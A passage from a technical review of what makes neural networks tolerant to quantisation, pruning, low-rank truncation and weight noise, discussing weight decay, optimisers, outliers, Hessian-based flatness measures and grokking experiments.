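Halving every weight halves both R and σ, so the relative error stays the same. For evenly spread weights at 4 bits, the typical error is about 7% of the typical weight, whether the weights range from −5 to 5 or from −0.05 to 0.05. In a network that normalises its signals, smaller weights make noise of a fixed size more harmful, because the noise is larger relative to the weights.

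A low overall norm therefore cannot explain tolerance to quantisation. Weight decay can improve this tolerance only if it reduces R/σ, by shrinking the largest weights more than the rest, or makes the loss less sensitive to a given relative error.

It could plausibly do the former. Weight decay pulls on each weight in proportion to its size, so the loss must pull back ten times as hard to hold a weight at 5 as at 0.5. With plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and when several inputs carry the same information, using all of them makes that penalty smaller. A single weight of 5 adds 25 to the sum, while 100 weights of 0.05 on such inputs have the same total effect and add only 0.25.

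Weight decay can also move outliers from one part of the network to another. A normalisation layer multiplies each channel by a learned scale, called its gain, and the network's function depends only on the product of this gain and the next matrix's weights for that channel. Developers usually exempt the gains from decay, so when decay shrinks the weights, training can compensate by raising the gains, which makes the activations larger. In early experiments on a small OPT model, Bondarenko and colleagues found that applying decay to the gains as well greatly reduced the outliers, with similar full-precision performance. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that, in many layers, the gains varied more in the model variants that rounding degraded more.

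The gains cannot be the only cause of the outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) replaced the separate gains for each channel in GPT-2 with a single gain for all channels, and the outliers persisted.

Ahmadian and colleagues also measured the rounding error directly in one attention layer. The error in the incoming activations was 6.9 times as large after fp16 training as after bf16 training, and the matrix's largest singular value, which limits how much it can amplify an error, was 4 times as large. By the argument about relative error, neither figure is conclusive alone, because the signal may have grown as well. Their comparison with OPT is more informative. OPT's rounding error was 27.7 times that of their own model, but its activations varied only 1.8 times as much, so its relative error was about 15 times as large, which is an effect of spread. They did not measure the curvature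 of the loss, so weight decay may also have changed that.

### Optimisers, outliers and the spread of errors

A developer can also change the optimiser without changing the architecture. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, while plain gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one number. Adjusting steps separately may let a few channels grow far larger than the others.

Researchers often measure this with kurtosis, which is about 3 for a bell curve and rises when rare extreme values dominate. *From Attention to Activation* trained GPT-2 models with several optimisers and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which, like Adam, uses a separate step size for each weight) and about 3 with plain gradient descent.

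Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used this idea to train a language model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. They replaced Adam with Muon, which makes the singular directions of each update roughly equal in strength. At 4 bits the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, against 1,818.56 for the Adam model. But they also made two changes to the architecture, giving each normalisation layer a single gain and adding a learned matrix after the token embeddings. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that the optimiser's contribution has to be separated from that of the architectural changes.

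The project's code release, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), allows a partial separation because it lists smaller runs on 100 billion tokens, including one that changed only the optimiser. The table gives their 4-bit results with and without a Hadamard rotation. This rotation mixes the channels before rounding, which spreads an outlier over all of them. A matching rotation of the weights keeps the network's function the same.

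| Optimiser, original architecture | Excess kurtosis | Score and perplexity, plain rounding | Score and perplexity, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 26.8; 80,000 | 26.9; 30,000 |
| Muon | 361.35 | 26.3; 800,000 | 33.1; 24.8 |

Muon alone cut the kurtosis to a fifth, but under plain rounding the model was as useless as the one trained with Adam. The change of optimiser made a large difference only when combined with rotation. Muon alone therefore cannot explain the full method's success under plain rounding.

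In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared six optimisers on one architecture. They took each model when it reached a common validation loss, so that models of the same size were about equally good before rounding. Then they rounded weights and activations to 4 bits, giving each row its own grid. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks after rounding. They used only three of the optimisers at the largest model size.

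| Optimiser | 350 million weights | 760 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) | 49.2% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Shampoo | 53.9% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| Muon | 47.4% | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| Scion | 49.8% | 53.7% | – |
| PSGD | 50.1% | 52.1% | – |
| SOAP | 49.1% | 46.2% | – |

Vlassis and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser changed accuracy after rounding by 16 points in models with 1.5 billion weights, a far larger effect than Ahmadian and colleagues report for any setting. This is the strongest evidence that training affects tolerance to rounding when the architecture is fixed. But Vlassis and colleagues tuned each optimiser's settings separately, so the difference may not come from the update rule alone. The ranking of optimisers also depends on the measure. At 500 million weights, Shampoo had the highest accuracy after rounding but also the highest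 test loss.

Outliers did not explain the ranking. Muon consistently had the lowest ratio of the largest activation to the median, and Shampoo the highest, but neither this ratio nor kurtosis correlated with accuracy after rounding. By contrast, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found a high correlation between kurtosis and 8-bit rounding error in small OPT models. Those models varied in architecture as well as optimiser, so both results can be right.

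To explain the mismatch, Vlassis and colleagues split the squared relative error after each layer into three parts:

error after a layer = inherited error + new error + interaction

The error after each layer combines the error inherited from earlier layers, as transformed by this layer, with new error from rounding this layer and an interaction that depends on whether the two point the same way. The inherited error dominated in nearly every case. Outlier measures describe only the new error, so they omit how much each layer amplifies the error it receives. In a hypothetical network of 17 blocks, an amplification of 1.2 per block would multiply an early error by about 22. Linear layers trained with Muon amplified errors the most, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo amplified them the least.

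The total error at the last layer did predict accuracy well, but this is unsurprising, because it measures how far rounding has changed the network's final signals. The split is more useful as an explanation, because it shows that an optimiser can reduce the spread of the activations while making the network more sensitive to error. The learning rate may also affect both the spread and the sensitivity. Under all six optimisers, higher learning rates produced larger outliers, yet *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* reported smaller rounding error at higher learning rates.

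### How weight decay favours low-rank matrices

Weight decay may affect low-rank truncation more directly than rounding. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, proved that gradient descent with weight decay pulls weight matrices towards low rank, whatever the data. The proof relies on weight decay steadily shrinking the contribution of older updates to the weights.

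For a fully connected layer with weight matrix W, the gradient of the loss with respect to W on one training example is a column vector (how the loss responds to each of the layer's outputs) times a row vector (the layer's inputs). This product has rank 1, meaning it has only one singular direction. The gradient for a batch of B examples averages B such matrices, so its rank is at most B.

With learning rate μ and decay setting λ, each step multiplies the old matrix by 1 − 2μλ and then subtracts the new gradient step. After n steps,

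W now = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ × W from n steps ago + the sum of n shrunken gradient steps

The sum has rank at most nB. The older matrix may have full rank, but its contribution shrinks exponentially. If the norm of W settles down, then after enough training W lies within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

B × log(2/ε) / (2μλ)

Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lower the bound. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the bound becomes infinite because the random starting matrix never fades.

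The bound is very loose. In one of their networks, with layers 10,000 units wide, B was 6, μ was 0.1 and λ was 0.008, so the old weights lose half their contribution about every 433 steps. For an error of 30% (ε = 0.3), the bound allows a rank of about 7,100. Storing a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix as a product of two factors of that rank would take 142 million numbers, more than the 100 million in the matrix itself. For language models, the argument puts almost no limit on rank. Each of Ahmadian and colleagues' batches held up to half a million tokens, so even one gradient could have full rank. Adam also adjusts each weight separately, which need not preserve low rank.

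The effect is stronger in experiments than the bound guarantees. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual image classifier, and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. As predicted, the count fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected the count. They found similar patterns in a vision transformer and several other designs. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) later proved a tighter bound on the rank for gradient descent with conventional weight decay.

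Galanti and colleagues did not compress these networks, but deleting 500 singular directions, each less than a thousandth as strong as the strongest, would make an error of at most 2.2% of the strongest. Truncation would do little harm mainly because it removes so little, even if the loss were sharply curved around the weights.

Low rank does not make a matrix easier to round. A rank-1 matrix can still have one very large row, which widens the spacing of a rounding grid shared by all the rows. Rounding errors are also not generally confined to the matrix's few singular directions. Low rank can therefore explain tolerance to low-rank truncation, and perhaps part of the change at grokking, but not tolerance to quantisation.

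### Training with noise in the weights

Developers can also train a network under the disturbance they expect. At each step, they add random noise to the weights, compute the gradient at the noisy weights and apply it to the original weights. By the trace formula, this on average minimises the loss plus a penalty on the trace of the Hessian. This training setting should therefore produce tolerance by flattening the loss, which agrees with the geometric explanation.

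Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, tested whether the best training noise is the noise expected in use. They had in mind analogue chips, which store weights as physical quantities and so reproduce them inexactly. They trained ResNet-18 on small images in 100 classes, with weight decay fixed, then added Gaussian noise to the finished weights. The noise grew with the largest weight in each filter, so that a network could not escape it by making all its weights larger. (As printed, their formula scales the variance with that weight instead of the standard deviation, which would still give larger weights some advantage.)

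The table gives accuracy on new images at four noise strengths. "Matched" means the training noise was as strong as the test noise, and the bracketed numbers are the training strengths that did best.

| Training method | Test noise 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.24% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| Matched noise | 77.64% | 75.82% | 70.43% | 59.39% |
| Best constant noise | 77.65% (0.05) | 76.26% (0.05) | 71.04% (0.06) | 61.36% (0.08) |
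| Best constant SAM | 79.12% | 76.82% | 66.51% | 53.61% |
| Noise, gradually increased | 78.26% | 77.00% | 72.43% | 65.27% |
| SAM, gradually increased | 79.49% | 77.13% | 68.11% | 60.24% |

Training on more noise than expected at test time gave the best accuracy at every noise strength, but it beat matched noise by only 0.01 percentage points at the lowest strength and 2 points at the highest. At the highest strength, accuracy varied by almost 3 points between draws of the test noise, so matching is close to optimal. Training on too little noise was worse than training on too much, and a network trained at a noise strength of 0.02 and tested at 0.07 reached only 50.12% accuracy.

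Jacobson and colleagues also derived a bound that helps explain the result. The expected loss under test noise is at most the training loss under stronger noise plus a term for the difference between training and new data. Strengthening the training noise raises the first term but shrinks the second, so their sum can be lowest when the training noise is stronger than the noise expected at test time. On a second set of images, the network trained with the strongest noise fitted the training data worst under noise but did best on new images at every noise strength.

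SAM scores higher than noise training under weak noise because its networks are more accurate before any noise is added. At a test strength of 0.02, the best SAM network fell from 80.27% to 79.12% (1.15 points), while a network trained on noise of strength 0.05 fell from 78.69% to 77.65% (1.04 points). At 0.03 the losses were 3.45 and 2.43 points. If tolerance means how little accuracy a network loses, noise training did at least as well as SAM throughout. The distinction between accuracy and tolerance also applies to simulations of a low-error chip, where SAM scored 80.28% and noise training 78.95%. Ordinary training scored 79.31% there, the same as without noise, so the chip's errors did almost no damage.

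SAM did worse at high noise because strong SAM training stalls. Early in training, a long step straight uphill lands where gradients are very small, so the network hardly learns. Starting with small perturbations and slowly increasing them helped both methods, but noise training remained 5 points ahead of SAM at the highest strength. For every method, Jacobson and colleagues also kept the network from the point in training where accuracy under test noise was highest. This probably favours SAM and ordinary training, because their accuracy under noise peaked and then declined, while that of networks trained with strong noise held steady.

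Flattening may explain only part of these gains. The noise on each weight grew with the largest weight in its filter, so training also favoured filters without a dominant weight. Jacobson and colleagues compared the flatness of the solutions but did not report the spread of the weights.

The exact shape of the training noise mattered little. When the test noise had heavier tails than a Gaussian, the best network trained on Gaussian noise scored 68.00% at the highest noise strength, against 68.27% for the best network trained on the heavier-tailed noise. This makes it plausible that noise training would also help with rounding, which the experiments did not test.

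Training with the rounding itself is more common. Vlassis and colleagues trained language models from scratch with weights and activations rounded to 4 bits in every forward pass. At 1.5 billion weights, the relative loss of accuracy was 1.2% with Shampoo, 1.6% with AdamW and 2.1% with Muon, whose model had collapsed when they rounded it after training. This method also rotated the channels and chose where to clip the grid, which their plain rounding after training did not, so exposure to rounding was not the only cause of the improvement. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) likewise found no consistent benefit from Muon over AdamW when training with low-bit rounding.

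The same noise experiments show that architecture also matters. At a test noise strength of 0.07, training with constant noise raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 14 points over ordinary training. When both networks were trained with noise, a 50-layer residual network was also 14 points more accurate than a 9-layer one, at 64.9% against 51.1%. The deeper network already led by 7 points at a strength of 0.02, so perhaps half of its 14-point lead reflects better classification rather than greater tolerance.

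## Whether curvature predicts tolerance to noise, quantisation and pruning

Weight decay, SAM and training on noisy weights each help against some perturbations but do little against others. If one geometric property explained every kind of tolerance, measuring it would correctly rank networks by their tolerance to noise, quantisation and pruning. The trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian are the obvious candidates. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that both can change greatly while the network's function stays the same.

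### Rescaling a network without changing its function

The argument relies on the ReLU, a common unit that passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. Multiplying the weights going into a layer of ReLUs by 10 and dividing the weights coming out by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

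Suppose a single unit computes a·relu(wx), with a = w = x = 1, a target output of 1, and half the squared error as the loss. The second derivative of the loss is w² with respect to a and a² with respect to w, so the trace of the Hessian is 2. Rescaling w to 10 and a to 0.1 leaves the unit's function unchanged but raises the trace to 100.01. The largest eigenvalue also rises from 2 to 100.01, because the other eigenvalue is zero in both cases. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large, provided the original Hessian is not zero.

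Volume fares no better if one counts the whole connected low-loss region, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition suggests. In the example, every pair of positive weights whose product is close to 1 has a low loss. These pairs form a strip that gets thinner but never ends, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues showed that the same holds for every minimum of such networks with nonzero weights in both layers, so this measure makes them all equally flat. (The LLC avoids the problem by counting only volume near the trained weights.)

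Dinh and colleagues were writing about generalisation. Two networks with the same function generalise equally well, so a measure that differs between them cannot explain generalisation by itself. But two networks with the same function can differ in tolerance, as the unit shows:

| Perturbation | Rise in loss, a = w = 1 | Rise in loss, a = 0.1, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of typical size 0.1 on both weights | 0.010 | 0.50 |
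| Random noise of 10% of each weight | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Deleting either weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As the trace predicts, rescaling makes noise of a fixed size fifty times as harmful. The trace is therefore a good measure for the first row but misleading for the other two.

### Measures that allow for the size of the weights

The usual reply to Dinh and colleagues is to multiply each curvature term by the square of its weight. In the example, the sum of Hᵢᵢwᵢ² is 1 + 1 before rescaling, and 0.01 × 100 + 100 × 0.01 afterwards, which is 2 both times. The sum has a direct meaning. If each weight has independent noise whose typical size is a fraction c of the weight, then

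expected rise in loss ≈ ½ c² × sum of Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

Adaptive flatness measures scale the perturbation of each weight to its size. Relative flatness combines a layer's curvature with products of its weights. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes relative flatness as a measure based on multiplying the weights instead of adding noise to them.

*Minimum sharpness* (2021) instead uses the smallest trace that any rescaling of the layers can reach, which is again 2 for every version of the example unit. This describes the best-scaled version of the network, but noise acts on the weights as stored. If those are 0.1 and 10, a minimum sharpness of 2 understates the damage from fixed-size noise by a factor of 50.

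*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites a more general result, that flatness does not depend on the choice of coordinates if one specifies a measure of distance between weight settings and converts it along with the weights. Choosing this measure means deciding which changes to the weights count as equally large. It is hard to say which measure is right for generalisation, but for tolerance the perturbation determines it.

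The weighted sum Σᵢ Hᵢᵢwᵢ² suits pruning fairly well, because half of each term is the predicted increase in loss from deleting that weight alone. When many weights are deleted together, the predicted increase also depends on the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian.

If each layer has its own rounding grid, rescaling a layer stretches its grid by the same factor, so the damage does not change. The relevant quantity is then the sum over layers of each layer's trace times its squared grid step. If the whole network shares one grid, rescaling can cause very large errors. For example, a 4-bit grid from −10 to 10 has no zero level, and the level nearest to 0.1 is about 0.67. Rounding a to that value would make the example unit's output 6.7 instead of 1.

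### What tests of relative flatness found

In a classifier, relative flatness usually concerns only the last layer, which multiplies a vector of features h by a weight matrix W to give one score per class. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities p. The exact measure is expensive in large networks, so some researchers have used a simpler upper bound:

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²)

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the scores equally, which the softmax cancels. The function and the exact measure stay the same, but the bound can grow without limit. Statisticians often set the weights for one reference class to zero, and Opazo proves that this doubles the bound, on average over the choice of class, compared with a version whose rows average to zero. In five ten-class image classifiers, it multiplied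 the bound by 1.94 to 2.05. The bound for the same classifiers as trained was only 10–12% above its minimum, and weight decay brought it close to that minimum.

The bound is also unreliable as a training penalty. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with identical functions, shifted one network in each pair until its bound was 100 times as large, and trained both for one step with the bound in the objective. After that step, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. When the penalty used the centred version of W instead, they still agreed to within numerical error.

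Opazo correctly concludes that the bound is not a property of the function, but this makes the bound more useful for predicting tolerance. On a single example, the trace of the last layer's Hessian is ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²), so the bound equals that trace times the squared size of the weights. It is therefore proportional to the expected damage from noise that scales with the layer's typical weight. If a layer's bound doubles while its function stays the same, the expected damage from such noise also doubles, but the exact measure would not reflect the difference.

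Opazo also shows that a guarantee other researchers derived from the bound can fail for individual examples. The guarantee is that small changes to an input cannot raise the loss by much. It assumes that the slope is zero at a minimum, which is true of the average loss but usually not of the loss on a single example. Suppose three training examples have the same input, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best a network can do is to give label 1 a probability of 2/3. If a perturbation then lowers the score for label 1 by a small amount η, the loss rises by η/3 on each of the two label-1 examples and falls by 2η/3 on the other, so the average does not change to first order. In Opazo's version, which moves the input by 1%, the loss on a label-1 example rises more than 210 times as much as the guarantee allows.

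The same arithmetic applies to changes in the weights. Compression can leave the average loss almost unchanged while shifting individual answers much more. This fits Helcig and colleagues' finding that benchmark scores are preserved at lower precision than next-token probabilities are. Measures of average curvature, weighted or not, would not reveal these shifts in individual answers.

### Rounding depends on the coordinate axes

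Rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. Another is the *rotation* that engineers use to spread outliers before rounding. If R is a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity, and x is the input to a layer with weights W, then

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

In the new coordinates the Hessian has the same eigenvalues, and so the same trace. Random noise of equal size on every weight therefore does the same expected damage, and worst-case noise of a given length does the same damage.

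Rotating the weights changes the rounding error, because the quantisation grid is aligned with the axes. For example, rotating the row (4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1) with a normalised Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ½ or −½, gives (2.1, 1.7, 2.2, 2.0). The row keeps its Euclidean length, but its largest entry falls from 4 to 2.2. On a grid symmetric about zero, the step shrinks in the same proportion, and the error variance falls by 70%.

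The same rotation makes pruning much worse. Deleting the two smallest weights of the original row removes 0.3% of its squared length. After the rotation no weight is small, and deleting the two smallest removes 43%. Low-rank truncation is unaffected, because a rotation doesn't change a matrix's singular values. The rotation therefore improves tolerance to rounding, worsens tolerance to pruning and does not affect truncation. Since the Hessian's eigenvalues stay the same, no measure built from them alone could predict all three results.

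*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* lists rotation, scaling and grouping as common strategies for preserving performance at low precision. The benefit of rotation varies widely. In the Outlier-Safe Pre-Training runs, it rescued the 4-bit model trained with Muon but not the one trained with Adam.

Rotation can also be the wrong choice when each weight can have its own precision. For example, the loss 100w₁² does not depend on w₂, so w₂ needs no bits. After a 45-degree rotation, the loss depends on both weights, so both need bits.

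### A language model that fails at 4 bits but not at 8

*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) argues that flatness does not predict tolerance to rounding. The evidence comes from one model, Pythia with 160 million weights, and the paper reports no measurement of curvature. Rounding the weights of the final checkpoint to 8 bits raised perplexity by 0.79%, while rounding them to 4 bits raised it by 517%. Armstrong takes the small increase at 8 bits as a sign that something specific to the 16-level grid used at 4 bits causes the failure, and writes that a model can have almost no curvature in its steepest direction and still collapse at 4 bits.

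The two figures are close to what the second-order formula predicts. Converted from perplexity to loss, the rises are 0.0079 at 8 bits and 1.82 at 4 bits, a ratio of about 230. For the same range of weights, a 4-bit step is 17 times as long as an 8-bit step, so the formula predicts a ratio of 17², or 289. Each of Armstrong's 8-bit grids covered a whole row of weights, while each 4-bit grid covered only a group of 128, which should lower the ratio somewhat. Across the ten checkpoints that Armstrong lists, the ratio ranges from about 80 to 230, though the 8-bit figures are small enough that rounding in the published numbers noticeably affects it.

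Because the loss grows with the square of the rounding error, the error can be harmless at 8 bits and ruinous at 4 bits, so the model's behaviour at 8 bits is not evidence against a role for curvature. Armstrong found that the weights had fewer extreme values in the final checkpoint than in the middle of training, which makes outliers a less likely cause. The remaining explanations are a wider overall range of weights, a loss that is more sensitive to changes in them, or both, and only measurements of range and curvature could distinguish these.

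Other evidence favours curvature, though somewhat indirectly. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* examined the loss landscape of small models trained for the study, and suggests that higher learning rates and weight averaging reduce rounding error by leading to flatter minima. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) trained image classifiers to have a lower Hessian trace. In the resulting models, a single weight had to change by a larger amount before accuracy fell by more than 10%. The study concerned memory faults, most of which flip the top bit of a weight's exponent. Such a flip turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 10³⁸, so curvature near the trained weights can hardly be the whole explanation.

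### A memory network that survives rounding but not pruning

The clearest case of two tolerances coming apart is a small one. Tamamori (2026), in *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions*, studied an associative memory, a network that stores patterns and recalls them from damaged copies. It has 100 neurons, each with the value 1 or −1, and it stored 300 random patterns. For each neuron i and stored pattern μ there is one weight αμᵢ, which makes 30,000 in all. The neuron takes the sign of

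sum over patterns of αμᵢ × K(current state, pattern μ)

where K is a similarity that equals 1 for identical patterns and shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between them.

The network still recalled every stored pattern perfectly after its weights were rounded to 2 bits. When a fifth of the input bits were flipped, its accuracy stayed above 85%, close to that of the full-precision version. But deleting the smallest 10% of the weights caused a marked drop in accuracy.

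Much of the contrast arises because the weights cluster around 3 and −3, with very few near zero. Tamamori attributes the clusters to a balance between regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero, and the training loss, which pushes them away. If the weights ran from −4 to 4, a 2-bit grid would have levels at −4, −1.33, 1.33 and 4, so a weight of 3 would move to 4, a squared error of 1. Deleting the weight would give a squared error of 9 and also remove its sign. Moving weights outwards can even help, as Tamamori found that at low precision the neurons held their correct values by a larger average margin than before quantisation.

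Tamamori goes further and suggests that the network spreads information over all its weights, like a hologram, so that deleting any of them does harm. The evidence for this is thin and rests partly on how evenly one neuron's inputs influence it, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 means perfectly even). The value was 0.305, not much lower than the 0.347 for a network trained to have few nonzero weights.

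A rough calculation suggests a simpler reason. Two random patterns differ in about 50 of their 100 entries, which gives a similarity of about 0.018 at Tamamori's settings. So when the network sees a stored pattern, the weight that ties a neuron to that pattern counts about 55 times as much as the weight for a typical other pattern. Rounding preserves that weight's sign, but deleting it removes the largest single contribution to one bit of the output. On this reading, pruning fails because the remaining weights can do little to replace the missing one, which is close to the architectural account of redundancy.

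Tamamori derives the trace formula for rounding error but does not measure the Hessian, so the experiment cannot show whether the landscape is flat. The formula predicts that damage grows in proportion to the squared grid step, an exponent of 1. The fitted exponent was 0.80, based only on the bit-widths at which the margin had shrunk. However, rounding and pruning were tested on the same landscape, so whatever its curvature, the difference between their effects must come from the errors themselves.

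### Regularised networks that are sharper

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, also question the value of flatness. They trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, SAM and data augmentation (randomly rotated and cropped training images), using ten matched random seeds per setting. They then measured relative flatness, which despite its name is higher for sharper networks, and how much the loss changed under very small random weight perturbations. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 on small images in ten classes.

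| Training | Accuracy | Relative flatness | Loss change under random noise (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 35 | 0.000014 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 60 | 0.000034 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 | 0.000058 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 | 0.19 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 | 0.13 |

The unregularised network was the flattest and the least accurate. It scored 58.6% on corrupted images, against 71.4% for the best regularised network. Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a good function may need a sharp minimum. In a toy task with two rings of points, all their networks classified every point correctly, but they were sharper when the rings were closer together. When the gap between classes is narrow, smaller changes to the weights can cause misclassification, so part of a network's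 tolerance may come from the task rather than from geometry, architecture or regularisation.

The results seem to count against the idea that SAM or weight decay makes networks tolerant by flattening them, but there is a confound. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) argues that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, large weights and a very low training loss make the Hessian small. This is because the trace of the last layer's Hessian contains the factor 1 − ‖p‖², which approaches zero as the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

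If a two-class network's scores differ by 2, the favoured class has a probability of 88%. Multiplying all the last layer's weights by 5 raises that probability to 99.995% and makes exact relative flatness about 90 times lower, but leaves every predicted class the same. Noise in proportion to those weights flips the same predictions as before, because the noise has grown with the scores. The network has therefore become far more tolerant as measured by the loss, even though its accuracy under this noise is unchanged.

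Confidence could well explain part of Mason-Williams and colleagues' results. On a dataset with 100 classes, weight decay raised relative flatness from 32 to 137 and slightly lowered accuracy. It also cut the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.10, which is consistent with the regularised networks being less confident. Confidence probably does not explain all of the results, and the experiments were not designed to isolate its effect.

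Even measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights can disagree. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks on entirely random labels and tested them on the correct ones, relative flatness rose only from 34 to 47, while the Fisher–Rao norm, which reflects how fast the loss changes when all the weights grow together, rose from 0.03 to 283. With cross-entropy, the last layer's curvature depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the labels, so it can be low even when the network's predictions are confident and wrong.

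None of the main experiments rounds or prunes a network, and "robustness" in them means robustness to corrupted images. They therefore do not contradict Na and colleagues' finding that SAM-trained language models were flatter by a worst-case measure and withstood 8-bit rounding better. The experiments do show that regularisation need not reduce sharpness, so an experimenter who uses SAM to vary flatness has to measure the resulting flatness.

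### Matching the measure to the perturbation

The table lists the quantity that predicts the damage from each perturbation when errors are small and the slope of the loss is negligible. The last two columns show whether the damage changes when the weights are rescaled or rotated without altering the network's function. For pruning and truncation, the rescaling entries apply when the same weights or directions are removed before and after rescaling.

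| Perturbation | Relevant quantity | Rescaling layers | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal random noise on every weight | Trace of the Hessian | Changes damage | No effect |
| Worst-case error of fixed length | Largest eigenvalue | Changes damage | No effect |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Sum of Hᵢᵢwᵢ² | No effect | Changes damage |
| Rounding, one grid per layer | Each layer's trace times its squared grid step | No effect | Usually less damage if there are outliers |
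| Pruning | Hᵢᵢwᵢ² for each deleted weight, plus interactions | No effect | Usually more damage if many weights are small |
| Low-rank truncation | Curvature along the dropped directions times their squared strengths | No effect | No effect |

No single number can behave in all these ways, so no one geometric property explains every kind of tolerance. The weaker claim that curvature is one factor in each row still holds. The other factor is the size and direction of the error, which depends on how large the weights are, how they are spread and which axes the compression method uses. Architecture and training settings can change this error without making the loss landscape flatter.

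## Whether flatness or weight decay drives the change at grokking

Researchers have used grokking to study whether flatness or small weights make a network generalise. Knowing which does would not show whether the generalising network also tolerates weight perturbation better, because a flat network that tolerates perturbation can still give wrong answers on new data.

### Training with weight decay, SAM, both or neither

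Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization*, trained one- and two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the pairs for training. Harwani compared four conditions: no regularisation, weight decay, SAM, and SAM with weight decay. Each combination of network and modulus was run with five random seeds, and the SAM radius took nine values from 0.01 to 1.25. A run counted as generalising once accuracy passed 99% on both the training and validation pairs.

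None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, and neither did any of the 20 without regularisation, but 198 of the 200 runs with weight decay did. The table gives selected results for one-layer networks and modulus 97. On both sharpness measures, a higher value means a sharper network. The eigenvalues come from three of the five seeds.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Average epochs needed | Relative flatness | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
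|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | – | 27 | 0.0017 |
| SAM, radius 0.5 | 0 of 5 | – | 2.3 | 0.0003 |
| SAM, radius 1.25 | 0 of 5 | – | 0.06 | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 15 | 0.16 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 5,494 | 17 | 0.05 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 1 | 5 of 5 | 2,798 | 741 | 0.73 |

Low curvature is therefore not enough to make a network generalise. The networks that generalised were much sharper than those that only memorised, as measured by the largest eigenvalue. But as measured by relative flatness, the networks with weight decay alone were slightly flatter than the unregularised ones.

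Adding SAM to weight decay reduced the number of epochs needed to generalise by up to a factor of four. Harwani attributes this to flatness, but in one-layer networks most of the runs with both methods ended sharper than those with weight decay alone. SAM also computes two gradients per step, so it reduces computation by less than it reduces epochs. In two-layer networks the speed-up in epochs was at most about twofold, so SAM saved little or no computation.

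The networks do not divide cleanly into memorising and generalising groups. The memorising networks scored about 26–45% on the validation pairs, far above the 1% expected by chance. Many scored close to 30%, the share of pairs used for training, which memorisation could explain if some validation pairs were training pairs in reverse order. A few SAM runs scored well above 30% and may have partly generalised. Two-layer networks with weight decay alone averaged only 82–88% final validation accuracy, so some had generalised and then partly lost the ability. Their largest eigenvalues averaged in the tens of thousands, which may reflect this instability more than the generalising solution.

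Harwani argues that weight decay selects the generalising solution because that solution has a smaller norm. The paper does not list the norms, but they can be estimated because it reports the largest eigenvalue both with and without division by the squared norm. For one-layer networks and modulus 113, at least one network that generalised with weight decay had a squared norm of about 4,400 or more, compared with roughly 4,700 for the unregularised networks. The final norm therefore does not always separate the two groups clearly.

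### Two solutions with the same trace

To show that flatness need not distinguish memorising from generalising, Harwani built both solutions by hand in a two-layer ReLU network. Each input is a list of d entries, all 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The network computes

f(x) = sum over units of a × relu(w·x + b)

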